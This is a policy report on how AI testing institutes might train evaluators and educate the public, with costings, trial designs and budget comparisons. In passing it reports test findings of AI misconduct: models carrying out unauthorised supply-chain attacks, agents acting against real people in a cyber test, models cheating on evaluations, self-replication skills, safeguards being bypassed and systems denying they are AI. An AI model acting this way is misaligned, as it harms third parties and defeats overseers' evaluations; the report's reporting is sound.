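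South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards and testing body that also certifies AI products, issues a certificate for AI reliability specialists. The certificate is voluntary, and companies do not need to employ someone who holds it. Article 30 of the AI Basic Act lets the science minister support voluntary testing and certification of AI, including training people to do it, so the government can help the scheme grow without making it compulsory.

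Korea's AI testing institute at ETRI does not issue the specialist certificate, so the risk of a conflict of interest falls on TTA instead. If TTA certifies both a specialist and a product she worked on, it has a reason to avoid finding fault with either. Separate examiners and a published failure rate would help reduce this risk.

### What a course costs in staff time

An institute with 30 technical staff who each work 220 days a year has 6,600 staff-days to divide between teaching and other work. The five-day workshop for 20 people would need four testers for the week, or 20 staff-days, and perhaps another 20 staff-days for preparation and marking. Twelve workshops a year would then take 480 staff-days, about 7 per cent of the total, and reach 240 people.

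At seven per cent, the institute would give up nearly ten thorough model tests a year if each takes ten staff-weeks, or 50 days. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Staff-days a year | Share of staff time | People taught | Staff-days per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case: 30 staff, 12 full workshops | 480 | 7.3% | 240 | 2 |
| The institute has 100 staff | 480 | 2.2% | 240 | 2 |
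| Workshops are half full | 480 | 7.3% | 120 | 4 |
| Each workshop takes 80 staff-days | 960 | 14.5% | 240 | 4 |
| Only 10 of the 30 staff can teach | 480 | 21.8% of those ten people's time | 240 | 2 |
| Testers train teachers instead | 100 | 1.5% | 200 | 0.5 |

An institute the size of Britain's could run the whole programme with about 2 per cent of its technical staff's time. For a small institute, the fifth row is the most worrying, because if only ten of the staff can teach, each will lose more than a day a week. A director who looked only at the 7 per cent figure would miss this.

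The last row assumes that the institute runs a single, longer course for 20 university lecturers and professional trainers, which takes 60 staff-days. Half of them then teach the workshop once a year to 20 people each, and the testers spend four days helping each of these ten. The institute uses 100 staff-days to reach 200 people, a quarter of the staff time per person. The universities and training firms pay for the rest.

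Lecturers trained by the institute will probably teach less well than its testers, but they would have to be much worse before training them stopped saving staff time. If 80 per cent of people taught by testers pass a practical exam afterwards, the institute spends 2.5 staff-days on each person who passes. If only 40 per cent of those taught by lecturers pass, it spends 1.25 staff-days. Training lecturers takes less staff time per pass as long as more than 20 per cent of their students pass.

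Training others to teach workshops works less well for new methods, because the institute cannot train teachers in something its own testers are still working out. Testers should therefore run a new workshop once or twice themselves before training others to take over, and update those teachers afterwards.

A legal limit on teaching time would have the same effect on a small institute. If the legislature kept the 1 per cent in the model clause, an institute of 30 people would have 66 staff-days a year for teaching. That would be enough for one ordinary workshop or the longer course for teachers, but the course would leave almost no time to help the teachers afterwards. A small institute might therefore share the course with a neighbouring country's institute, or ask for a slightly higher limit in the first year.

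### Two older training schemes

Since 2001, the United States has trained government specialists in cybersecurity, a field close to AI testing, through CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service. The National Science Foundation runs the scheme with two other federal agencies. The scholarship covers tuition for a degree and adds a stipend of $27,000 a year for undergraduates and $37,000 for graduate students. In return, students must work in government, usually for a federal agency, for as long as they held the scholarship. For most of the scheme's history, more than nine in ten graduates found a suitable job.

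The federal government froze most hiring in January 2025, and agencies that had employed many CyberCorps graduates began to cut staff. Some students lost jobs they had already been offered. Under the scheme's rules, graduates who do not find a qualifying job within 18 months have to repay the scholarship as a loan. A master's student with two years of support who missed that deadline would owe $74,000 for the stipends alone, plus tuition. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had recommended in 2022 that the foundation adopt a strategy for managing the scheme's risks.

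A testing institute could copy the scholarship without this rule. The contract should pause the service deadline during a hiring freeze and cancel the debt if the government withdraws an offer. It could also count work for an outside evaluator or a university as service, because the country needs AI testers outside government too. Since testing institutes are small, they should offer only a few scholarships a year, each linked to a likely vacancy.

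Hiring freezes make little difference to the officials trained by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, because they already have jobs. Its training centre, the CFSSI, offers them short courses, many only a few days long, and a specialist qualification that takes about a year. Officials who complete a course return to their ministries and can apply their training the following week.

The French method improves the skills of people in government but adds few specialists to the country's total, so it would do little to relieve a shortage of outside evaluators. It is a better model for training officials. France's testing institute, which includes ANSSI, could add a two-day module on reading AI evaluations to the centre's programme.

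### Judging a course by what people can do afterwards

An institute should judge a course by whether it enables people to do something useful that they could not have done otherwise. It can test outside evaluators by giving each person two unfamiliar models a few months after the course, one with a planted weakness and one without, and asking for a report on both. The second model helps catch people who would report a weakness in any model. Someone from outside the institute should mark the reports without knowing who took the course.

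The institute also needs a comparison group, because people who apply for an advanced workshop are likely to do well even without it. If 40 qualified people apply for 20 places, the institute can choose by lottery and follow both groups. Suppose that a year later 12 of the 20 who attended evaluate AI for a living, as do eight of the 20 who did not get in. The workshop then added about four evaluators. With 40 staff-days spent on the workshop, the institute used ten days of its testers' time for each additional evaluator, five times the two days it spent per participant.

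Chance could easily produce a difference of four in groups this small, so the institute should combine the results of several workshops before deciding anything. It should also later offer places to some of the people who lost the lottery, which is fair to them and gives them a reason to answer its questions in the meantime.

Officials are easier to follow because their work leaves written records. The institute could compare the contracts a department signed before and after its staff took the course, and check whether the later ones require the supplier to name the version it tested and hand over the full results. For researchers, a useful sign is whether other people run the tests they have built. A test that three other laboratories use has probably done more for the field than a paper whose experiments nobody has tried to repeat.

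## Educating the public about AI

Outside evaluators who need an institute's workshop will apply for it, but members of the public have no such reason to seek out the institute, and most will never visit its website. An institute could offer them plain-language reports of its own tests, warnings, product ratings, material for journalists and teachers, or general courses on AI. The further an offer is from testing, the less the institute adds to what a school, broadcaster or ministry could do without it.

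### Plain-language reports of test results

An institute has no competition when it reports its own results. For two years Britain's AI Security Institute mostly shared its results with government and AI companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* for governments, industry and the public, bringing together its tests of more than 30 models.

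Some of the findings are easy to follow. On average, models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. The testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, but the expert effort required differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. A broadcaster could not have produced these results, although it could explain them to far more people.

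Other findings are easy to misread. The institute wrote that models now beat its expert baseline on some chemistry and biology questions "by up to 60%". The biology baseline was 38 per cent, the average score of people with doctorates or similar experience on a deliberately hard test, so the best model scored about 61 per cent. That is a big difference, but many readers will picture something else when they hear that AI is 60 per cent better than a scientist. The institute also wrote in its summary that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. This refers to the length of hacking task that a model can finish half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need.

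The institute could catch such problems cheaply by giving a draft to 20 people with no technical background, asking each to explain the main findings in their own words, and rewriting any sentence that several of them get wrong. In its factsheet on the report, the AI Security Institute named public understanding as an aim, along with building trust and highlighting its "world-leading" work. It listed policy, research and work with developers as uses, but did not mention checking what readers had understood.

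The report also has limited practical use for ordinary readers because it does not compare named models or developers. Later posts on the AI Security Institute's blog do name models. In September 2026, for instance, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised "supply-chain attacks" in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also disclosed an incident that only it could have reported first-hand, in which AI agents in one of its cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The public would still need someone to explain that a supply-chain attack means tampering with software that other people will install.

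### Warnings about specific hazards

An institute that discovers a danger can also test the advice before it warns the public.

The British institute already has material for such warnings. *Ask Don't Tell*, which it published in April 2026, found that a user's phrasing affects sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. The title could almost serve as advice to the public. In June the institute released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, covering text and speech in five languages. If some systems deny it, people should know that asking a caller "are you a machine?" is a poor check. The National Cyber Security Centre, which already advises the public, could pass on both points.

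People may not act on such advice. The closest good evidence concerns phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into clicking on a harmful link or giving away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation divided the staff at random into five groups of about 3,950 and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about that particular email. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

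On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's, which means that training stopped about 17 of every 1,000 recipients from clicking. The content of the email mattered much more. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but 30.8 per cent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of the staff clicked at least once.

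More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. Staff who completed an interactive session were 19 per cent less likely to fail later tests than those who received one but did not finish it. Careful people may be more likely to finish, but Grant Ho and colleagues think the content probably helped too, because completing a static page had no such benefit.

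The organisation's compulsory yearly security course did no better. Staff who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. This comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that making a course compulsory may not make it effective.

An institute should expect a web page about cloned voices to have a small effect too. That can still be worthwhile if the warning takes little work to produce. If a million people receive a scam call and a warning protects 1.7 per cent of them, perhaps a week of a tester's time has protected 17,000 people. A hospital that takes thousands of staff away from their work for training needs a much bigger effect to justify the time.

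The phishing results may also understate how well some kinds of advice about AI would work. Criminals design phishing emails to get past whatever readers have learned. A chatbot that invents a legal case is not designed to deceive, so teaching people to look the case up might work better than teaching them to recognise a fraud. That should be tested in a trial rather than assumed.

According to the trade news site HR Dive, the phishing researchers advised organisations to focus on technical protection, such as two-factor login and password managers that work only on the correct website. The same advice applies to AI. If the institute finds that cloned voices can fool a bank's telephone security, it should tell the bank before it tells the customers, because a better security check protects everyone, including people who never read warnings.

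### Ratings of products

A rating takes less effort to use than a warning, because people see the rating when they are about to choose. The best-known example is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County display in their windows. The county introduced the grades in January 1998, two months after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection records, sales tax data and hospital admissions from 1996 to 1998 to measure the effect of restaurant hygiene grades. They found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the grades were introduced, a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue. Afterwards, a restaurant's revenue was 5 per cent higher with an A than it would have been with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne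 illness fell by 20 per cent relative to the rest of California.

The last result has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) pointed out that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness would probably have fallen anyway. The same analysis showed the same "effect" in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. In a working-paper version, they added that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions. With so few outbreaks, a sound analysis of these data could miss even a large benefit.

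Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply, but agreed that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but their comparison cannot distinguish such an effect from the end of the outbreak, and nobody knows whether the grades prevented illness.

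There is better evidence that customers notice ratings. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent. Presenting the same information more prominently, as an alert on the worst restaurants, reduced it by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

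A rating also depends on the inspectors behind it. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier article by Daniel Ho on more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, found serious problems with grading in practice. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and inspectors' scores in New York were inconsistent. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that when Maricopa County in Arizona made grading voluntary for restaurants, only 58 per cent of inspections led to a grade online. Testing institutes mostly depend on developers' cooperation, so they could expect similar gaps in their ratings.

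Ratings are difficult to apply to AI mainly because they rely on the customer's self-interest. Diners avoid a dirty restaurant because they could fall ill themselves, but many of the dangers that testing institutes study would harm people other than the user. Someone who wants help with emails gains nothing personally by choosing the model that is best at refusing to help make a biological weapon. The rating would also show criminals which model to try first.

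Public ratings are suited to harms that affect the user, such as invented medical advice, leaks of private data or a chatbot that pretends to be human. Each rating would have to name the version tested and expire when the developer changed it, which may happen often. The institute could design or check the tests to make sure the methods are sound. A consumer organisation could then issue the ratings and deal with complaints from companies that scored badly.

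### Material for journalists and teachers

Journalists and teachers already have an audience, so an institute can reach many people by helping a few of them. Before publishing a story about a test, a journalist mainly needs to talk to someone who ran it. For example, the British institute found that models' success rate in its self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. These tests measure skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. A hurried editor might write "AI can now copy itself". A tester could explain in ten minutes that the tasks were simplified and that the institute had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

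The institute could publish a one-page note with each major result, stating what the testers did, what the model did, and which headlines the result would not support. Writing it would take a few hours. A university press office could edit the note, but only the testers would know which misunderstandings were likely.

The most distinctive material the institute can offer teachers is its logs of what models did in tests. In July 2026 the British institute reported that it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A class could read a shortened log from an open-weight model, find the point where the model cheated, and debate whether to count the result. Pupils would learn that a high score needs checking, which will still be true when today's models are obsolete.

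A curriculum organisation should turn the log into a lesson, since testers don't know what 14-year-olds find difficult. If 5,000 teachers each taught the lesson to a class of 25, it would reach 125,000 pupils and take up a few days of the institute's time.

### General courses, and what Canada is doing

Canada has not asked its testing institute to provide a general introduction to AI. Instead, the industry ministry, which hosts the institute, launched a National AI Literacy Initiative on 9 September 2026 with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), a research rather than a testing institute, based in Edmonton. Amii has long experience of teaching and says it has reached 1.3 million learners worldwide (Amii, 2026).

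The initiative has three courses, all free to learners.

| | Students | Educators | All Canadians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | College and university students | Teachers from kindergarten to grade 12 | Anyone |
| Length | Three hours | Six chapters | About 90 minutes |
| Where to find it | Institutions that join a consortium | Openly online | Community organisations at first, then openly online |
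| Planned start | 21 September 2026 | First chapter on 21 September, the rest during the autumn | 4 December 2026 |

Learners take the Canadian government's free AI basics course at their own pace, without an instructor, and the government is providing $13 million (Mountjoy, 2026, *Canadians can sign up for the government's free AI basics course*). By comparison, Amii's subscription platform costs $139 a year and offers four foundation courses and more than 100 other modules and events (University of Alberta, 2026, *Amii and U of A launch critical workforce-ready AI training platform*).

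The public course covers how AI works, where it is useful, and risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, described it as being for "every Canadian—my mom; anybody" in an interview quoted in BetaKit's *Minister says Canada's national AI literacy training will go live next month* (2026). It will not be open to everyone at first, because Amii intends to use feedback from the first groups in community organisations to prepare the version that anyone can open online.

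No enrolment figures or results for the three courses appear to be public yet. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026) gives targets of up to one million students and more than 50,000 educators. Amii gives 2031 as the date for the educator target.

The student target looks ambitious. The student course builds on an earlier consortium supported by Google's charitable arm. Amii (2025) expected to reach about 125,000 students a year, or one in four, when the consortium had 29 member institutions with more than 500,000 students. The consortium has since grown to 61 institutions with more than 900,000 students. At the same rate, it would reach about 225,000 a year and need more than four years to reach a million. The phishing trial showed that opening a course is much easier than finishing it, so the ministry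 should publish completions separately.

Organisations other than Amii could also have provided such courses. In February, for example, Education News Canada (2026) reported on a separate series of free, bilingual AI modules on Ontario's online learning platforms. The testing institute could still contribute by sending Amii a page of recent findings a few times a year. This should be easy to arrange because both work with the same ministry.

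It is harder to say what the courses are for. When the prime minister, Mark Carney, presented the national AI strategy in June, he said that Canada ranked near the bottom internationally in AI training, literacy and trust. Barrie 360's *Free AI training for every Canadian* (2026) adds that the strategy describes a "major adoption gap" and treats closing it as the foundation for everything else. In an interview with Nichols (2026), in *Q&A*, Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, instead emphasized that literacy could help Canadians have difficult discussions about AI.

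Teaching people about AI can conflict with encouraging them to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, partly because it seemed more magical to them. This correlation does not show that a course would make anyone less willing to use AI. But if a good course did make some people more selective, a ministry that judged it by adoption would be promoting AI rather than teaching about it.

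### Can people learn to judge AI?

People can learn some specific skills quickly, at least in a laboratory. In 2025 Katie Gray of the University of Reading and colleagues tested 664 people on telling photographs of real faces from computer-generated faces. Without training, people with ordinary face-recognition ability identified only 31 per cent of the fake faces, worse than guessing. After about five minutes of training on common mistakes in these images, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth, a separate group with ordinary ability identified 51 per cent.

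This is a large improvement for five minutes of training, but people still missed about half of the fakes. The participants were also volunteers who expected fake faces, so the study resembles the early laboratory studies of phishing training, which looked promising until researchers tried similar training on busy employees. And the training depends on mistakes that newer image generators may no longer make. A lesson on counting teeth could soon do harm if people conclude that any face with normal teeth is real.

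A general course has a wider aim that is harder to test. A quiz at the end can show whether people remember what bias means, but not whether a month later they will question an AI system's answer about their tax bill. The face study supports short, practical exercises on a specific task, but it provides little evidence that 90 minutes of general explanation will change how people use AI.

### Whom people believe

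Researchers more often ask people whom they trust to build or govern AI than whom they trust to explain it, but the answers are still a useful guide. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2023), a survey of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, found that 76 to 82 per cent had confidence in national universities, research organisations and defence organisations to develop, use and govern AI in the public interest. Respondents had the least confidence in governments and commercial organisations, with about a third reporting little or none.

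These figures do not show how much people would trust a testing institute, because it is part research organisation and part government. Trust may also depend on how the findings are presented. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented the Trends Report as a national achievement, saying the UK had set out a clear view of advanced AI "for the first time". Readers who distrust the government may discount the findings because of this presentation, and would have more reason to do so if ministers controlled the wording.

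The institute could test whose advice people are most likely to follow by showing several thousand people the same warning, attributed at random to the institute, a minister, a university or a well-known broadcaster. If that is the broadcaster, the institute should give it the material and accept less of the credit.

### Explaining uncertain risks

An institute can easily alarm people by giving them a frightening figure without telling them what they can do about it. It can just as easily reassure them too much by saying "We found no evidence that models do this," which means little unless the institute also explains how hard it looked.

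Britain's AI Security Institute is careful to state the limits of its findings in its technical writing. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that one model's result held for a particular test set-up, a limited amount of computing, an 80 per cent success rate and tasks similar to those used. It also notes that only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Specialists need all these details, but most other people would stop reading, so a public version has to keep the few limits that affect what they should do.

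Here is how an institute might write a warning about cloned voices, with invented figures:

> In March we played copied voices over the phone to 20 people who knew the real speaker well. The copies fooled 14 of them. We had not warned them, and people who are on their guard may do better. We do not know how often criminals use this method. If a relative calls and asks for money, we advise hanging up and ringing them on a number you already have. We will repeat the test in September.

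The warning gives the total from which the 14 people were counted, so readers are less likely to mistake that number for a share of the whole population. It also states what the institute does not know and gives advice that works whether the method is common or rare.

Officials sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports a series of experiments on this question, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. So "between 10 and 18 people in 20" is probably better than "there is some uncertainty about this figure". The experiments used subjects such as unemployment and migration, where readers are used to official statistics, so the results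 may not hold for something as unfamiliar as a model escaping human control.

### How quickly the material ages

The eight-month doubling time in the Trends Report was out of date within about two months. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Two models then did considerably better than either trend predicted, and the institute wrote that it could not yet tell whether this was a new, faster trend.

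The difference matters for planning. In a year, the tasks become nearly three times as long with a doubling time of eight months, and nearly six times as long with 4.7 months. A school that printed the eight-month figure in a textbook would still be teaching it years later.

Other findings have lasted better. The report estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, close to the four to seven months that the AI Security Institute measured for hacking skill in July 2026. The measures differ, but a reader who relied on the older figure would not be far wrong.

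The institute should therefore put a review date on everything it writes for the public, set according to the subject. Figures on what the best models can do may need checking every three months. Advice to call a relative back on a known number could last for years, because it works however convincing the fake call is. Courses and textbooks should contain the lasting advice and link to a page of current figures, which the institute can update in an afternoon. By late November 2026 the institute's blog listed many newer results but no second Trends Report, so readers who wanted an overall picture still had to start from tests of models released by October 2025.

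### A simple way to check whether it works

An institute can test a warning about cloned voices with the help of a bank. The bank sends the warning to a random half of its customers and, three months later, compares how many in each half have sent money to a fraudster. This measures the behaviour the warning is meant to change, and the bank already records most of it, so customers don't have to fill in a survey.

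Like a professional workshop, a public course can use a lottery. If the course begins in community organisations, as Canada's does, the organisers can draw lots to decide which ones start at once and which start six months later. The later group serves as the comparison group.

Just before the second group starts the course, the organisers give both groups the same task. Each person receives an AI system's answers to two practical questions, perhaps one about a tenancy and one about a train refund. One answer is correct, and the other contains a mistake that a two-minute search would reveal. The organisers record who checks the answers, who accepts the mistake and who rejects the correct answer. They count rejections of the correct answer to find out whether the course has taught people to distrust everything.

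Six months is a reasonable delay between the course and the test, because a test on the last day would miss any later decline. In several studies that Grant Ho and colleagues reviewed, people's scores on security quizzes rose after training but returned to their old level within four or five months.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. If the course raised the share who check from 30 to 40 per cent, about 350 people in each group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting it. If it instead reduced mistakes from 15 per cent by only 1.7 percentage points, as in the phishing trial, the organisers would need about 6,600 people in each group. Both numbers would be higher if they randomly assigned whole organisations instead of individuals, but a programme that hopes to teach a million people can manage either.

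Before the first lesson, the ministry should also write down the smallest improvement that would justify continuing. If the target is a rise in checking from 30 to 35 per cent and the rate reaches only 32, the ministry can rewrite the course or spend the money on something else. A written target also prevents anyone from claiming afterwards that a two-point rise was the aim.

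## Paying for training and public education

Most testing institutes could not afford a national AI course, and the smaller ones would struggle to pay for regular workshops. The table lists their budgets and the main proposals to change them, as of early December 2026.

| Institute | Sum | Period | Average per year | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66m | 2025/26 | £66m | Budget published October 2025 |
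| Britain | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m | Plan published October 2025 |
| Britain (extra) | £120m | Not stated | Unknown | Announced October 2026 |
| United States | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | Appropriated |
| United States | $120m | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20m | Proposal: committee bill, June 2026 |
| United States | $300m | Fiscal 2027 to 2029 | $100m | Proposal: discussion draft, June 2026 |
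| Canada | C$50m | Five years | C$10m | Announced 2024 |
| Australia | A$29.9m | Four years | A$7.5m | Announced late 2025 |
| Singapore | S$10m | Each year | S$10m | Old: 2024 |
| South Korea | ₩10bn to ₩20bn | Each year | ₩10bn to ₩20bn | Old and tentative: 2024 |
| India | ₹200m | First budget, no period given | Unknown | Old and tentative: 2024 |
| Japan | No comparable figure | | | About 23 staff in 2024 |
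| European Union | No comparable figure | | | The AI Office is part of the European Commission and also regulates |

The British plan comes from DSIT (2025), the science ministry that hosted the institute until July 2026. The plan cut the institute's budget by £6 million and then held it at £60 million a year, enough to "maintain current operations". The sum does not rise with prices, so with inflation of 2 per cent a year it would be worth about 6 per cent less by 2029/30. The institute would have had to drop some of its existing work to take on a new teaching duty.

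The extra £120 million changes this, but it is hard to tell by how much. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the money as an investment in testing, research and technical standards. It does not mention teaching or give the period the money covers. Four days later, Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported that the Budget included the sum, also without giving a period.

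Another item in the same package suggests that the funding may end in March 2029. The Treasury promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs, while Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), a Reuters report, listed £23 million in total for research on AI's economic impact. If these are the same item, the money lasts a little over two years, which would fit that date. If that guess is right, the institute would receive about £50 million a year on top of its £60 million. If the £120 million has to last until March 2030, the increase is nearer £35 million a year.

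The American figures are harder to compare because Congress funds agencies in two steps. An authorisation permits spending up to a set sum, and a separate appropriation provides the money. Only the $10 million for 2026 is an appropriation, and it is also a maximum because it is worded as "up to" that amount. At the exchange rate in the Reuters report, the British institute's £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times as much.

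Nobody in the American debate seems to think $10 million is enough. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the White House's science director told lawmakers the institute would benefit from more resources. According to Roll Call, Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the committee bill, called the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment because it was not yet possible to know exactly how much the institute needed. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that his discussion draft with Lori Trahan also authorises $100 million a year. Even if the draft passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money before the institute could receive it.

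### What share a programme would take

Australia's institute has a budget of A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. If the government asked it to run a training programme costing A$1.5 million a year without giving it more money, the programme would take a fifth of its annual budget.

The programme would take about a fifth of the budget, but its effect on testing could be greater because an institute cannot quickly get out of its employment contracts or its agreements to rent computing power. If these commit three-quarters of the budget, the director can reallocate less than A$1.9 million a year, and the programme would take about 80 per cent of that. The rest would have to cover every unexpected test, including urgent ones.

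A programme of the same size would cost Britain's institute roughly £750,000, little more than 1 per cent of its planned budget. A small country without Britain's budget will therefore give up a far larger share of its testing to run the same course.

Canada's literacy programme shows that public education is expensive relative to a testing institute's budget. The government is providing C$13 million for the programme, which would have cost the institute 26 per cent of its five-year budget if it had paid for the programme itself.

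The programme is still cheap for its size. If it reached its target of a million students and nobody else took part, it would cost C$13 a student. If only a quarter finished, it would cost C$52 for each student who did. No testing institute could teach people individually at that price, so the Canadian government was right to pay for the courses separately.

The British government also funds AI skills through other bodies, and gives them much more money. DSIT (2026) lists the £187 million TechFirst programme and AI Skills Boost, which aims to train 10 million workers by 2030. In June the government added a £200 million fund to help businesses learn about and adopt AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026). Either sum would cover more than three years of the testing institute's original plan. The institute does not need to fund general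 courses, though it could use a little of the money for those courses to explain its findings to the people who write them.

### General budgets and ring-fenced money

The simplest way to pay for teaching is from the institute's general budget. The director can then cancel a workshop and spend the money on a test when an important model arrives. This flexibility suits occasional workshops but works poorly for a two-year fellowship, because the student needs to know that the second year will be funded.

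A general budget also leaves the institute exposed to its ministry's priorities. DSIT's plan allowed the ministry to take money from programmes that underspent, for instance because few people applied for grants, and to favour those that produced results. This is a sensible way to manage a large research budget, but it would give the director of a half-empty course a reason to fill the places with anyone available, since empty places could reduce the institute's funding the following year.

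In Britain, accounting rules could make it harder to spend the institute's budget on teaching. The £60 million a year is research money, and DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* explains that the ministry counts research as capital spending, separate from day-to-day costs. The usual international definition of research includes the work of doctoral students but excludes ordinary courses. A government accountant would probably accept a fellowship for developing new tests as research, but might object to a public course on spotting cloned voices. Departments also need the Treasury's consent to move capital money into their day-to-day budgets.

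Day-to-day money is also scarcer. In 2025–26 DSIT had £14.5 billion of capital and less than £1.2 billion for day-to-day spending. More than two-fifths of the day-to-day budget was depreciation, an accounting cost that can't be spent on teaching. The government has set research budgets to March 2030, but most day-to-day budgets only to March 2029. Anyone who adds public education to the British institute's mandate should therefore ask which budget would fund it.

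Ring-fenced money, which an institute may spend only on a named purpose, solves some of these problems. It lets the director promise a student two years of support and stops the ministry from quietly spending the money elsewhere. It also protects the tests, provided the institute cannot top up the courses from its testing budget.

The disadvantage of ring-fencing money for a course is that the institute will tend to spend it whether or not the course is still useful. If a university starts to offer an equally good workshop, a director with a general budget can stop teaching and pay for more tests. A director with a ring-fenced budget would have to return the money, and so might argue that the university's workshop is different. Since only the institute's staff can judge whether the course is still needed, the ministry should give them less reason to defend it by setting an end date for the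 ring fence and letting the institute keep part of the money for testing if it closes the course early.

### Transfers and grants

Another department can pay to train its own staff. In Britain it can do so through a budget cover transfer, which lowers one department's spending limit and raises another's by the same amount. DSIT moved a net £65 million of its capital budget to other departments this way in 2025–26, including money for life sciences that went to the health ministry and the governments of Scotland and Wales.

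A department that pays for training through a transfer has a reason to check whether it worked. If the health ministry pays £50,000 to have its buyers trained, it will want to know whether they now write better contracts, and it is less likely to send people who have no use for the course. But departments with money will get the training first, and a small regulator that urgently needs to understand AI may get none. The institute could offer a few free places to such regulators and charge larger departments the full cost.

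Transfers are a poor way to fund permanent staff because departments usually agree to them one year at a time. An institute that hires two teachers with transferred money may have to pay them from its testing budget if the other department does not renew the transfer. Transfers are safer for single courses and secondments.

A transfer from TechFirst to the institute could be particularly useful. One per cent of the programme's £187 million would be £1.87 million, enough to pay several people there for years to turn test results into material for teachers. The programme would receive findings it cannot produce itself, and the institute would not have to cut tests to supply them.

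With a grant, the institute pays a university or another partner. This uses the institute's money but saves its testers' time. The American discussion draft would also create grants and prizes through NIST and the National Science Foundation, including one to broaden participation in AI research, education and workforce development. A university could then run a course without using the testing institute's budget.

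Paying a university by the number of people it teaches has the same flaw as giving the institute an attendance target. If the next grant depends on how many students pass the university's own exam, the exam will become easier. The institute could instead withhold part of the payment until an outside examiner has tested the students on an unfamiliar model.

The institute should make only a small part of a university's grant, perhaps a tenth, depend on how many students pass. In a class of 20, two or three students may fail because of illness or a badly chosen task. A university that could lose half its grant through bad luck would either refuse to take part or admit only students who already knew the subject. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model likewise implies that bonuses should be smaller when the measure of performance is less reliable.

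### When an institute should charge fees

Fees are easiest to defend when the student's employer will profit from the course. An auditing firm that sends an engineer to a five-day workshop can charge clients for her new skills, so taxpayers have no obvious reason to pay for her training.

Suppose a tester costs the institute £150,000 a year, including pension and overheads, and works 220 days. A workshop that takes 40 staff-days then costs about £27,000 in staff time. A room and computing add £3,000, bringing the total to £30,000, or £1,500 for each of 20 places. That is a modest price for commercial training, and most firms that need the course could pay it.

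Twelve full workshops a year would bring in £360,000, enough to employ two more testers and make up for most of the time the institute spent on teaching. But finding those testers may be difficult. METR, an outside evaluator, could raise money more easily than it could hire. Until the new testers start, the workshops take up staff time that the institute needs for testing.

Fees can also distort what the institute teaches. A director who relies on the income will be slow to close a profitable workshop, even after universities can teach it. Firms may ask for an easy course with an impressive title, while a university researcher who would make better use of the training may be unable to pay. The institute can reduce these problems by charging no more than the full cost, which is the normal rule for British public bodies, and by reserving some cheaper places for students and non-profit organisations.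 Its ministry should not count on the fees when it sets the testing budget.

Charging officials makes less sense. When one department pays another for a half-day briefing, the government as a whole gains no revenue and has to process an invoice. The institute also wants officials to understand its reports, so it should not put them off with a bill. A fee is reasonable for a long course, however, because it discourages departments from sending people who do not need it.

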